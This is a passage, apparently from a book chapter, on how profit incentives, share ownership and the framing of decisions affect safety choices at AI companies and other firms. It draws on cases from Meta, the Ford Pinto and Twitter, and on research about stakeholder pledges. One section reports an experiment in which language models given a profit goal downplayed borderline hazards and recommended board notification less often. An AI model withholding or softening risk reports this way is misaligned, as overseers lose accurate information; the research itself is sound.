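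The chapter applies this reasoning to the staff revolt that restored Altman in November 2023. OpenAI's staff were waiting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, and his dismissal put that sale at risk. The chapter describes its account as speculation. Many employees may simply have trusted Altman more than a board that would not explain its decision.

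The sums have grown much larger since then. *OpenAI said to buy back $7 billion of employee shares* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the financial site JRJ, lists three sales by OpenAI's current and former staff: $1.5 billion in 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in August 2026. Outside investors bought shares in the first two sales, but OpenAI paid for the third. That $7 billion would cover the improved terms above for 10,000 data workers for 30 years, though OpenAI received shares in return.

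According to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June. In one sale earlier in 2026, Anthropic's employees sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors wanted to buy, possibly because they expected a better price after the listing. That fits the chapter's picture of employees who pay close attention to the share price. But employees who have sold shares have less financial interest in the price and can more easily resign on principle, so the theory should apply less well to them.

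### Linking pay to safety

As one remedy, the chapter considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it would have great power over employees' pay. A board that increasingly favoured profit could set easy goals, and research cited in the chapter found that executives nearly always meet the social and environmental targets in their contracts. The chapter would prefer an outside referee modelled on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

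Another problem is that such shares usually depend on performance over about three years, while the worst consequences of a researcher's work may appear much later. Companies could measure performance over a longer period, but few people would join if they had to wait 20 years for their pay.

A company could instead pay its staff in cash. The chapter suggests raising the money with bonds the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, but says enough investors are unlikely to buy them. Anthropic no longer has trouble finding the money, since it had about $131 billion on hand even before its listing, far more than the start-ups the chapter is about. It could afford to pay more in cash and less in shares, though some recruits would then prefer a rival whose shares might make them rich.

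### Researchers who leave or object

Employees who are hard to replace have power over executives who neglect the mission, just as they do over a mission-driven board. If Nottingham is right that fewer than 100 people can lead research towards superintelligence, losing even five of them over a question of principle would hurt a company. Senior staff who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, and Jan Leike joined them after he too resigned from OpenAI.

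A drawback of leaving over safety concerns is that the employees who remain are less worried on average. Jan Leike's move probably did more for safety research at Anthropic than for caution at OpenAI.

Anthropic's employees also have a formal vote, through a special class of shares described in the company's prospectus. These shares are for staff other than the co-founders, carry no right to profits, and can vote on only a few matters. As Mowshowitz reads it, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That could protect the company if the trust strayed from its purpose. But if the Harvard Law Review chapter is right, it also lets people with very valuable holdings of Anthropic shares overrule trustees who have no shares.

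### Staff doubts about the strongest models

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research.

Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that both companies endorsed the statement. It did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, so signing took little courage and put nobody's shares at immediate risk, especially since any future limit would also bind rivals. Still, a simple version of the superstakeholder theory would not predict that some of the richest employees in the industry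 would ask for a way to slow the work that had made them rich.

By November some employees were going further in private. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be made safe enough to release. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought their executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. Two dozen anonymous sources can't establish how common these views are among thousands of employees, but their accounts show that some employees still voice concerns despite holding valuable shares.

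OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. It did not say how long the delay lasted or whether employees had asked for it.

The two companies' staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A company that did this would lose sales but could still use the models to build better ones, which is the core of Anthropic's business plan. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". That is true, but the argument also serves Anthropic's commercial interest in selling its models.

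### Decisions that staff have changed

The clearest case of employees pressing for restraint was at Google in 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

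Anger among its staff also helped make OpenAI back down over its exit agreements, although bad publicity probably mattered as much. Google and OpenAI both gave up little, since the Maven contract was tiny compared with Google's revenue and OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's shares.

Employees have had less success when more was at stake. OpenAI's Model Behavior team objected to the flattering HH model but was overruled because the model had done well in user tests, and Leike's team never got the computing power it had been promised. A company would find it much harder to ignore a few dozen essential researchers who refused to work on its next big training run, but there is no public record of any group trying this.

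## How the choice is put to the people who decide

When OpenAI overruled the team that objected to the flattering HH model, it saw the decision as a choice between good measurements and a few experts' doubts. It could equally have asked whether to release a model that might harm its most vulnerable users, and it might then have decided differently on the same facts. Psychologists call it a framing effect when the way a choice is described changes what people choose.

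Suppose six more weeks of testing would cost an AI company $300 million in sales. The testing would prevent accidents with an expected cost of $500 million, of which the company would bear $100 million. Its leaders could frame the decision in at least four ways.

| How they put it | What they ask | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Profit or safety | Are we willing to give up $300 million for safety? | Depends on their values |
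| No conflict | Will the testing pay for itself? | No, because it saves the company only $100 million |
| A fixed allowance | Does it fit within this year's limit of $50 million? | No |
| Winning for the sake of safety | Will a careless rival overtake us in those six weeks? | Depends on what they think of their rivals |

Leaders who ask only whether the testing pays for itself, or whether it fits the allowance, never have to consider the $400 million of damage to other people.

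### Profit or safety

Amodei said in a February 2026 interview, "The pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible." Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he also said Anthropic was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold a year.

Leaders who talk like this admit that safety costs money, so their staff can ask how much the company is willing to give up. But the word "survive" made the choice look starker than it was. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion, and somewhat slower growth would hardly have ended it. A leader who thinks the company's existence is at stake will find almost any precaution too expensive. Calling all of it "safety" also hides large differences in cost. Anthropic's weapons classifiers, for example, cost it far less than a long pause would.

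### No conflict at all

In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents about fraudulent advertising on Meta's platforms. Meta denied any conflict. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company fought scams aggressively because users, legitimate advertisers and Meta itself did not want them (reply reprinted with the article in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*).

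But Meta warns investors in its financial disclosures that action against illicit advertising does "adversely affect our revenue" and that the effect may become material. Both statements could be true if Meta expects to lose money now and earn it back through users' trust, but then profit and users' welfare conflict at least for a while.

A company that believes profit and people's welfare don't conflict may protect people only where doing so is good for business. According to a 2022 document, Meta told its staff to focus on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those scams might upset advertisers and public figures and so reduce revenue. An ordinary user who lost money to a fake investment adviser had much less influence on Meta's revenue. Safety staff estimated that by 2023 users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that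 Meta was ignoring or wrongly rejecting 96% of those reports.

### A fixed allowance for protection

A company can also decide in advance how much it will give up, as in Shlegeris's model of a safety budget. Reuters found what looks like a real example at Meta. According to a February document, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. Meta's revenue for those six months was about $90 billion, so the limit was about $135 million.

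Stone replied that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Other documents give this some support. Meta estimated that ads for scams and other banned products had brought in 10.1% of its revenue in 2024, and executives planned to cut that share to 7.3% within a year, a drop of 2.8 percentage points, or nearly 19 times the 0.15%. But Meta may have expected honest advertisers to buy much of the vacated space, which would have made the lost revenue far smaller. A limit on one team also may not have applied to the whole company. Meta says the 10.1% was too high because it included many legitimate ads. The manager still seems to have treated the 0.15% as a limit, since the same message told staff to be cautious.

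Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months just from scam ads that carried a higher legal risk. Unless other advertisers bought the space, the team could have removed only about 4% of that revenue before using up its $135 million allowance.

Honest ads that the team blocked by mistake also counted towards the limit. Meta therefore treated a dollar lost by blocking fraud the same as a dollar lost by blocking an honest advertiser. This gave the team a reason to act only when it was nearly sure, and Meta did ban advertisers only if its software was at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud. When the software was less certain, Meta charged suspected advertisers higher prices instead. Stone said that tests of the higher prices showed fewer reports of scams and only a slight fall in advertising revenue. A measure that reduces revenue so little fits easily within such a limit, whether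 or not it is the best way to protect people.

Meta had already shown that it could do much more to reduce banned ads. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut their share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue from 19% to 9%. Chinese advertisers were spending about $18 billion a year, so ten percentage points came to about $900 million over six months. Reuters reported that Meta then disbanded the team, after a change of strategy and input from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and that the share was back to about 16% by mid-2025. Meta says that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

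A minimum allowance can help a protective team because the team doesn't have to argue for every dollar. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power was meant to work this way. A maximum hinders the team, because once the team reaches it, nobody has to consider how many people the next measure would protect.

### Winning commercially as the means to safety

Amodei has also said that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company". Anthropic argues that careless rivals would then lead the development of AI, and gives this as a reason for not pausing alone. If that is right, commercial success protects the public. Instead of weighing profit against safety, the company has to weigh the risk that its own haste causes a disaster against the risk that a more careless company takes the lead and causes one.

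Let *p* be the chance that the company leads, *a* the risk of disaster if it does, and *b* the risk if a rival leads. The total risk is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

A company that skips a precaution to move faster raises *p* but also *a*. The table uses invented numbers to show what might follow.

| Situation | Chance the company leads | Risk if it leads | Risk if a rival leads | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
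| Company takes the precaution | 30% | 10% | 20% | 17.0% |
| Skips it, at a small cost to safety | 35% | 11% | 20% | 16.9% |
| Skips it, at a larger cost to safety | 35% | 12% | 20% | 17.2% |
| Skips it at a small cost, and rivals cut corners too | 35% | 11% | 21% | 17.5% |

Skipping the precaution makes the world slightly safer if it adds one percentage point to the company's own risk, and more dangerous if it adds two. It also makes the world more dangerous if rivals respond by becoming a little less careful. Nobody can estimate such risks to within a percentage point, so leaders could easily reach either conclusion, whether they were honest or mainly wanted to make money.

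The argument is true only if the company is considerably safer than the rival that would otherwise lead. If it is no safer, moving faster cannot reduce the total risk. The extra speed or revenue must also improve its chances of leading, and must not provoke its rivals into hurrying just as much. Finally, instead of always using its lead to get further ahead, the company must at some point use it for safety, for example by spending several months on testing while its rivals are behind.

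The argument is an excuse if it always leads to the most profitable choice. One warning sign is that a company never says in advance when it would slow down, or what evidence would persuade it that it was no safer than its rivals. Another is that every company can make the same argument about its rivals. Amodei left OpenAI partly because he thought it was not focusing enough on safety, but OpenAI's leaders could also believe the world is safer if they win, and the two sides can't both be right about who should lead.

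The people who judge whether Anthropic is the safest developer also own large amounts of its stock. *Ethical Breakdowns* (Bazerman and Tenbrunsel, 2011) describes "motivated blindness", people's tendency to miss information when noticing it would hurt their interests. It gives the example of credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave top ratings to poor-quality mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Motivated blindness affects honest people too, and research suggests that knowing about a conflict of interest does not necessarily reduce its influence.

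Anthropic has not used the argument to justify everything. It refused the Pentagon's terms, though it could easily have said that keeping the Pentagon as a customer would help a careful company win. The argument is less convincing when Anthropic applies it to self-improving AI. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic says it needs this technology to avoid losing to its rivals. But self-improving AI may be what would add most to *a*, so Anthropic would need a large safety advantage over its rivals to justify developing it quickly.

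### How small penalties can make matters worse

Leaders usually describe a choice in the way that suits them, so a company's description may only reflect a decision it has already made. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides how to present the choice.

*Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) reports experiments in which people acted as plant managers deciding how much to run pollution-control equipment, which was expensive to run but protected people's health and the environment. Some managers faced weak inspections and penalties, and others faced none. In the first two of the three studies, people facing weak penalties cooperated less than people facing none, even though a small penalty would give anyone who simply compared costs and benefits a reason to pollute slightly less.

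The likely explanation is that the penalty changed what people thought they were deciding. They tended to see polluting as an ethical question when there was no penalty, but as a business question of whether it was worth the fine when there was one, and the fine was small. A large fine can still work, because people who are calculating costs will then find it cheaper to comply.

In 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported a similar effect outside the laboratory. When some Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, more parents came late.

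Meta's documents contain a calculation of this kind. The company expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam ads, while the ads with a higher legal risk brought in about $7 billion a year. A document from November 2024 said that this revenue would almost certainly exceed the cost of any settlement with regulators, and that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to. Stone denied that this was the company's policy. California's fines for breaking a published AI safety policy may also be small enough that a large developer would pay them rather than follow its policy.

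Other experiments show that a label can affect what people choose even without a penalty. Weber, Kopelman and Messick review a 1999 study by Pillutla and Chen in which people decided how much to contribute to something that would benefit their whole group. They cooperated more when the money was for a social event than when it was for a joint investment. The financial language seems to have made self-interest look normal to them.

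Incentives matter as well. In a 1991 study that Weber and colleagues also describe, pairs of people played purchasing agents bidding for a limited supply of truffles. Both did well if both bid low, but each could do better by outbidding a partner who bid low. People who had learned to cooperate in earlier rounds kept cooperating with new partners. The experimenters then changed the payoffs to strongly favour competition, which did more than anything else to break down cooperation. Overall, past experience and payoffs had roughly equal effects. A better description of the choice may therefore help an AI company's leaders resist moderate commercial pressure, but it is less likely to help against extreme pressure.

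The people in these experiments had no shareholders, and their jobs did not depend on what they chose. The studies are good evidence that how a choice is presented can change what people choose, but they are not good evidence of how large the effect would be in a boardroom.

### Ford's recall routine and the Pinto

Ford launched the Pinto, a small car, in 1970. Its fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind, and more than two dozen people were killed or injured before Ford recalled the car in 1978. In crash tests before the launch, eight of 11 cars suffered potentially catastrophic ruptures. The other three had been modified to protect the tank. One possible modification would have cost $11 a car.

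A Ford memo that later became notorious compared the costs and benefits of such a change.

| Item | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each | about $137 million |
| Deaths prevented | 180 at $200,000 each | $36 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 at $67,000 each | about $12 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 at $700 each | about $1.5 million |

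The benefits came to $49.5 million, so the change looked too expensive. The result depended heavily on the value of a life, which a federal safety agency had put at $200,000. At about $690,000, the benefits would have equalled the costs.

Bazerman and Tenbrunsel use the Pinto as an example of "ethical fading", in which people stop seeing the moral side of a decision. They suspect that few if any of the executives thought their choice was unethical, because a formal calculation had made it look like purely a business decision. They also say Ford worked out that lawsuits would be cheaper than repairs, but the memo's figures are for costs to society, not damages Ford expected to pay. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz argued in 1991 that Ford wrote the memo for regulators and that it was about fires in cars that rolled over. The memo is therefore weak evidence of how Ford decided what to do about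 the Pinto's rear-end fires.

*Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (Gioia, 2013; first published in 1992) is a better source, written by the man who became Ford's recall coordinator in 1973. Gioia had protested against the Vietnam War as a student and joined Ford hoping to make business more responsible. He took over about 100 active recalls, more than half of them for safety reasons, and constantly received reports of other possible faults. To cope, he looked for faults that occurred often or had an obvious cause. The few reports of burning Pintos showed neither a frequent fault nor an obvious cause. One report included photographs of a car in which several people had died, and he filed that report with the rest.

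Gioia once saw a burned Pinto at a company depot and was so disturbed that he asked his department to consider a recall. His colleagues wondered why he had raised the case, since it did not meet their usual criteria, and everyone, including Gioia, voted against a recall. After learning about the crash tests, the department considered the car again. It compared the Pinto with other small cars and found that it was the worst, but not by much, and Gioia again voted against a recall.

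Gioia describes no calculation of lives against money in the recall office's discussions. He doesn't remember seeing a strong ethical side to the case while he worked there, and he owned a Pinto himself, which he later sold to his sister. He argues that people in busy jobs follow mental "scripts" that guide what they notice and how they respond, and that his script included nothing about ethics. Ford's lawyers had also banned the word "problem" in favour of "condition", which discouraged alarm.

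This is one man's memory of decisions that he admits he has reason to excuse. He also considers a harsher explanation, that he went along with the company to keep a good job. But selling the car to his sister is hard to explain unless he really failed to see the danger.

AI companies could make the same mistake. OpenAI's release process included no formal test for sycophancy, so the objections to HH did not meet any criterion the company had set in advance for stopping. Some AI companies' safety policies also compare their risks with those of competitors, much as Gioia's department compared the Pinto with other dangerous cars. Gioia doubts that codes of ethics help, because they are too general to come to mind during ordinary work. He recommends training people on realistic cases that interrupt their routine and make them think.

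### Looking for a business case or accepting tension

In a 2014 article in the *Academy of Management Review*, Tobias Hahn and co-authors compared two ways managers can think about social and environmental problems. Some managers look for a business case, meaning that solving the problem would also help the company financially. Others accept that the company's goals conflict and try to keep all of them in mind.

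The article predicts that managers who look for a business case will notice fewer problems, mainly those with a clear link to profit, but will act on them quickly and in familiar ways. It expects managers who accept tension to notice more problems and consider more far-reaching responses, but to hesitate more because they see the drawbacks of every option. The article is theoretical, so it does not measure how large these differences are.

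Each approach would suit different decisions at an AI company. A manager looking for a business case would probably adopt the weapons classifiers quickly, since they cost little and reassure customers, but might overlook harm to strangers that never affects sales. A manager who accepts tension is more likely to notice that harm, but may still be undecided when the company needs to stop a dangerous model. Rules made in advance, such as OpenAI's deadline for pausing work after a serious alert, can help in urgent cases.

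### Language models with a profit goal

Companies increasingly use AI to read reports and decide which ones managers need to see. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (Eric So, 2026) describes an experiment at MIT that tested whether telling a language model to pursue profit changes these decisions. The experiment used eight models that could reason before answering, including OpenAI's o4-mini, xAI's Grok 3 Mini, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

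Each model acted as an assistant at a fictional cleaning-products company with annual revenue of $85 million. It read one document and reported what it found, how serious the finding was and whether the board should know. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters. In another, near misses were concentrated on the night shift. The third concerned a cleaner whose eye-irritation score was on the border between two hazard categories. In every case, a company expert gave a plausible reason not to worry.

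In some trials, the models received no goal. In others, they read that their main objective was to maximise the company's profitability, along with a warning against both raising routine matters and missing serious ones. In a third set, they also read about the consequences of each kind of mistake. The study ran every combination 50 times, for 3,600 trials in all. Three AI models, one of them also among the eight being tested, judged whether each answer had dismissed the risk. They agreed with human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other.

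The profit goal made the models 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss the risk, or 5.4 points when the instructions described the consequences of both mistakes. It had a larger effect on whether they recommended telling the board. They did so in 74.4% of trials without a goal and 60.5% with the profit goal, a difference of 13.9 points.

More than 99% of the models' written reasoning acknowledged the danger, whichever instructions they had, but their use of financial arguments changed. With no goal, the models cited money as a reason to raise the alarm in 56% of their reasoning, for example because lawsuits would cost more than an investigation. With the profit goal, that fell to 46%, while the share using money to dismiss the risk rose from 24% to 36%. The models with the profit goal also rated the same facts as less serious, although So acknowledges that they may have been rating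 the effect on the business rather than the danger to people.

The effect varied widely between models. Dismissals rose by about 21 percentage points for o4-mini and by more than 15 for Grok 3 Mini, but hardly changed for Claude, Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen. The effect also appeared only in borderline cases. When a document described an obvious danger, such as an immediate fire-safety violation, every model recommended telling the board, whatever its goal. In a borderline case, dismissing the risk is not necessarily wrong, and a board that hears about everything may miss what matters, so the experiment does not show that the models' judgment was better without the goal.

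A further study of 3,240 trials with four models compared different goals, without the warning about raising routine matters.

| Goal | Change in dismissals, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Maximise growth | +9.7 |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 |
| Use sound business judgment | +7.2 |
| Serve stakeholders | +6.4 |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 |
| Safety only | +0.6 |

The safety goal made practically no difference. The paper argues that this rules out simple obedience, because an obedient model with a safety goal should have become more cautious. But the models may already have been trying to be safe, so the instruction added nothing. The results for stakeholders and for profit plus safety narrowly missed statistical significance, and the study was too small to show whether they differ from the result for profit alone. The study therefore provides no good evidence that adding "and safety" to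 a profit goal solves the problem.

### Delegating such judgments to AI

An instruction to maximise profit can lead a model to hide a hazard, even if the executive who wrote it never intended that. A company can give the same instruction to thousands of copies of the model, and they will tend to make the same choice, whereas one human manager among many may be disturbed enough by a burned car to report the hazard. If the copies hold back their reports, the board will not see them.

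Executives may also feel less responsible for what a model does than for what they do themselves. In an experiment that Bazerman and Tenbrunsel describe, one group read that a drug company raised the price of a cancer pill from $3 to $9, and another read that the company sold the drug to a smaller firm, which raised the price to $15. The first group judged the company more harshly than the second did, even though patients paid less in its version. People who read both versions judged the sale to be worse. AI could become another such intermediary, unless someone compares what it did with what the company would have had to do itself.

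One remedy is for a company to have a model rate the danger without giving it any business goal, and to leave the question of cost to people who can see that rating. Having the model reason at greater length may also help. In a small follow-up, this reduced the effect on o4-mini from about 20 percentage points to 3. All eight models in the main experiment date from 2025, so a company would need to test the newer model it uses.

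Repeating So's main experiment would cost about $123, so any company could cheaply test its own model by giving it the same reports with and without a profit goal. Ford could not have rerun Gioia's two votes with different instructions, but an AI company that lets models review its safety tests can check how much its own wording affects their answers before relying on them.

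## Whether leaders' values change decisions in companies generally

A carefully worded question helps only if the people answering it care about more than profit. The leaders of several AI companies say they do, but outsiders can judge them by only a few years of decisions at a handful of companies. Research on ordinary companies covers thousands of leaders over several decades.

Researchers have studied three separate questions that people often confuse: whether leaders' public statements predict how their companies behave, whether leaders who are free to favour stakeholders do so, and whether it matters who the leader is. The answers can differ. A chief executive who never mentions stakeholders may still pay staff generously, and signing every pledge may change nothing. Even if nearly all leaders ignore their staff when they sell a company, the few exceptions may run their companies very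 differently.

### The Business Roundtable's promise to all stakeholders

From 1997 the Business Roundtable's official position was that "corporations exist principally to serve shareholders". In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a new statement promising to deliver value to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well. Many large companies did not sign, so researchers could compare the two groups.

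Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *‘Stakeholder’ Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show*, asked each signatory's company who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 companies that answered, 47 said their board had not approved it. Boards normally vote on major changes, so Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the chief executives did not expect to change much. They accept that some chief executives may have thought their companies already treated stakeholders well enough.

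Only about three in ten signatories replied. Bebchuk and Tallarita see no reason why companies that had consulted their boards would be less willing to say so, and if anything one would expect them to be more willing. Even if half the companies that didn't reply had obtained board approval, nearly two-thirds of all those asked would still have signed without it.

A second test, *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022), draws on more than 600 documents from 128 listed American signatories, covering the two years after the statement. Most companies that updated their governance guidelines kept a commitment to put shareholders first. Directors' pay still depended heavily on the share price and never on how stakeholders fared. Shareholders submitted more than 40 proposals asking what the companies were doing to carry out the statement. Bebchuk and Tallarita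 examined the responses of 26 companies. All 26 opposed the proposals, and most said explicitly that signing did not require them to change anything.

Martin Lipton and William Savitt, whose law firm advises corporate boards, replied in *More Myths from Lucian Bebchuk* that companies had no reason to rewrite their rules, because the existing rules already let them help stakeholders. They pointed instead to what signatories had done, such as JPMorgan Chase's commitment of billions of dollars to minority communities and Nike's work on a shoe with very low carbon emissions.

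The reply is fair about bylaws, because a company can raise wages without amending them. It is weaker on the shareholder proposals, where investors asked directly what would change and companies answered that nothing had to. But companies trying to defeat a proposal have a reason to say that. Lipton and Savitt's examples don't settle the matter, because companies that never signed also run such programmes, and some of the programmes are good for business. A better test would compare the actions of signatories with those of similar companies that didn't sign.

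### How the signatories behaved

*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) made that comparison using records of penalties for breaking federal law. It covered 141 signatories and 3,961 other listed companies, weighting the others to resemble the signatories as a group in size, profitability, growth and several other respects.

In 2018 and 2020, the signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely than their peers to have at least one violation in a given year. The difference was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 points for environmental ones. Their carbon emissions were no better than their peers', and on some measures worse. They did not improve relative to their peers after signing, whether Raghunandan and Rajgopal compared single years or two-year periods.

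Penalties record only the violations that inspectors catch, so they are an imperfect measure of how a company behaves. The violations also vary greatly in seriousness, and the median fine for a breach of workplace safety rules is under $10,000. Well-known companies may attract more inspections and complaints, and comparing companies of similar size only partly corrects for this. A company that attracted many inspectors in 2018 probably still did in 2020, so the finding that signatories did not improve is more convincing than the finding that they were worse to begin with. Raghunandan and Rajgopal accept that improvements could have come later.

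Dammann and Lawrence (2024) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, using ratings of companies' environmental and social performance. Among 2,864 companies, signatories scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on treatment of employees in 2019, after adjusting for size and finances. They also scored higher on human rights, communities and the environment, and most of these differences remained in 2021. They had no reliable advantage on responsibility to customers.

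The two studies differ mainly in how they measure good conduct. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories had higher ratings, but they cite research showing that ratings mostly reflect how much a company discloses. A company can get a good rating by publishing a long report on workplace safety while inspectors are fining it for unsafe workplaces. Dammann and Lawrence chose ratings that they consider relatively objective, and accounted for large companies having more resources for disclosure. These choices reduce the problem, but companies can still influence ratings more easily than fines.

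Dammann and Lawrence also examined what companies did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which avoids the problem with ratings. Signatories were slightly more likely than other companies to end their business in Russia. Leaving cost companies money, but public pressure to leave was intense and Russia was a small market for most American companies.

They argue that a statement might predict conduct because insincerity is risky. A chief executive who signs one and then treats staff badly may be publicly shamed and become known as dishonest. Someone who never meant to keep the promise is more likely to face those consequences, and so has more reason not to sign. By this reasoning, a statement is informative only if people can tell when a leader breaks it. A promise of "value for all stakeholders" is so vague that hardly any decision clearly breaks it, whereas a promise not to show advertisements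 would be easy to check.

Even on Dammann and Lawrence's reading, signing the statement does not show that a leader would give up profit. In their view, chief executives who sign are telling investors that they consider good treatment of stakeholders essential to long-term shareholder value, and would favour stakeholders when two options seemed equally profitable. Dammann and Lawrence do not think the statement rejects the principle that companies exist for their shareholders.

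### What leaders negotiate when they sell a company

Leaders may act on their values when the law allows it, even if little of what they say about those values may be reliable. The best time to test this is when they sell the company. After a sale, the former shareholders have their money and gain nothing if the buyer treats the staff well. Any protection that the leaders negotiate for employees therefore only costs the shareholders money, unless it makes the business more valuable to the buyer.

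The state laws that let directors consider stakeholders cover decisions about whether and how to sell a company. Labour unions supported many of these laws in the 1980s and 1990s because they feared takeovers would lead to dismissals. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, examined how leaders used this freedom in 105 sales of listed companies to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019. Private equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and have strong incentives to cut costs. Earlier research found that employment at listed companies that private equity firms bought fell 13% over two years compared with similar companies.

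In 95% of the sales, the leaders negotiated no limit on the buyer's freedom to dismiss staff. In the rest, the agreement gave employees no right to enforce the limit. A later draft of the study, covering 110 sales, gives a figure of 97%, but it also mentions five sales with some provision on employment, which would make it 95%. The leaders obtained much more for shareholders and for themselves.

| Who benefited | What the leaders obtained in the 110 sales |
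|---|---|
| Shareholders | On average, 30% more than the earlier share price |
| Executives, as a team | Typically $13 million on their own shares and $8 million in other payments |
| Employees the buyer kept | The same pay and benefits for about a year, in 68% of sales |
| Local communities | A vague pledge to keep the headquarters where it was, in 8% of sales |
| Customers | A promise to respect the existing privacy policy, in one sale |
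| Suppliers, creditors and the environment | Nothing |

When investors bought the food company Heinz in 2013, Heinz's leaders obtained pledges to keep the headquarters in Pittsburgh and continue local philanthropy. Two months after the sale closed, the company announced it would cut 600 jobs, 350 of them in Pittsburgh. Heinz's executives made about $214 million on their shares and received another $179 million in compensation-related payments.

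The leaders had bargaining power. Negotiations typically lasted almost six months, and in 78% of the sales the leaders got the buyer to improve its offer. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita therefore considered other reasons the leaders might have been unable to help their staff, and tested each by looking at the sales where it was least likely to apply.

| Possible reason | Sales used to test it | Protection for stakeholders in those sales |
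|---|---|---|
| The law was unclear about favouring stakeholders over shareholders | 37 in four states whose laws expressly give shareholders no priority | About as little as elsewhere |
| Shareholders would have voted against a lower price | 30 with a premium above 25% and support from over 70% of shares | Almost none; one buyer agreed to keep 25 named employees and another to keep the headquarters for a year if commercially reasonable |
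| Courts might have required the highest possible price | 58 in states whose courts had rejected that rule | No limit on dismissals in 95% |
| Boards still held old-fashioned views about shareholders | 16 from 2017 to 2019, when talk of stakeholders was common | None of any significance |

That leaves the leaders' incentives as the most plausible explanation. Directors and executives own shares, and their careers depend partly on pleasing shareholders, but they gain nothing if former employees keep their jobs. The study did not compare leaders with different incentives, so its tests support this explanation only indirectly, by eliminating others.

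The study also leaves out sales that never happened. Leaders who cared greatly about their staff might have refused to sell to private equity, which would leave a sample made up mostly of those who cared less. A sale is also a leader's last important decision at a company. Someone who must face the same employees next year has more reason to treat them well, out of self-interest as well as ethics. The study is strong evidence that legal permission to consider stakeholders does not lead most departing leaders to protect them, but weaker evidence about how leaders behave in ordinary years.

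The pattern extends beyond private equity. *Stakeholder Capitalism in the Time of COVID*, by the same three authors, covers all 122 acquisitions of listed companies for more than $1 billion between April 2020 and March 2022. The leaders again obtained large gains for shareholders and themselves but almost no protection for employees, even though many people expected dismissals and the pandemic had made losing a job riskier.

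### The sale of Twitter

Twitter's leaders had promised for years to look after employees and to uphold values such as civic integrity and human rights. In April 2022, Elon Musk agreed to buy the company. When technology shares fell, he tried to withdraw. Twitter sued, and he completed the purchase in October at the full price.

According to *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo, 2023), Twitter's shareholders other than Musk gained more than $10 billion from the company's sale to him, a premium of about 38% over the earlier share price. Twitter's leaders did not try to secure any of that gain for employees. They apparently did not even ask Musk for an informal assurance about jobs or for information about his plans. They also negotiated no protection for the company's stated values, despite signs that he might abandon them.

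Musk dismissed about half of Twitter's 7,500 or so employees within days of taking over. One per cent of the shareholders' gain, $100 million, would have paid each dismissed employee about $27,000. Twitter's leaders did not ask for this, although people who think companies can choose among measures at a range of costs would expect well-meaning leaders to make such a cheap concession.

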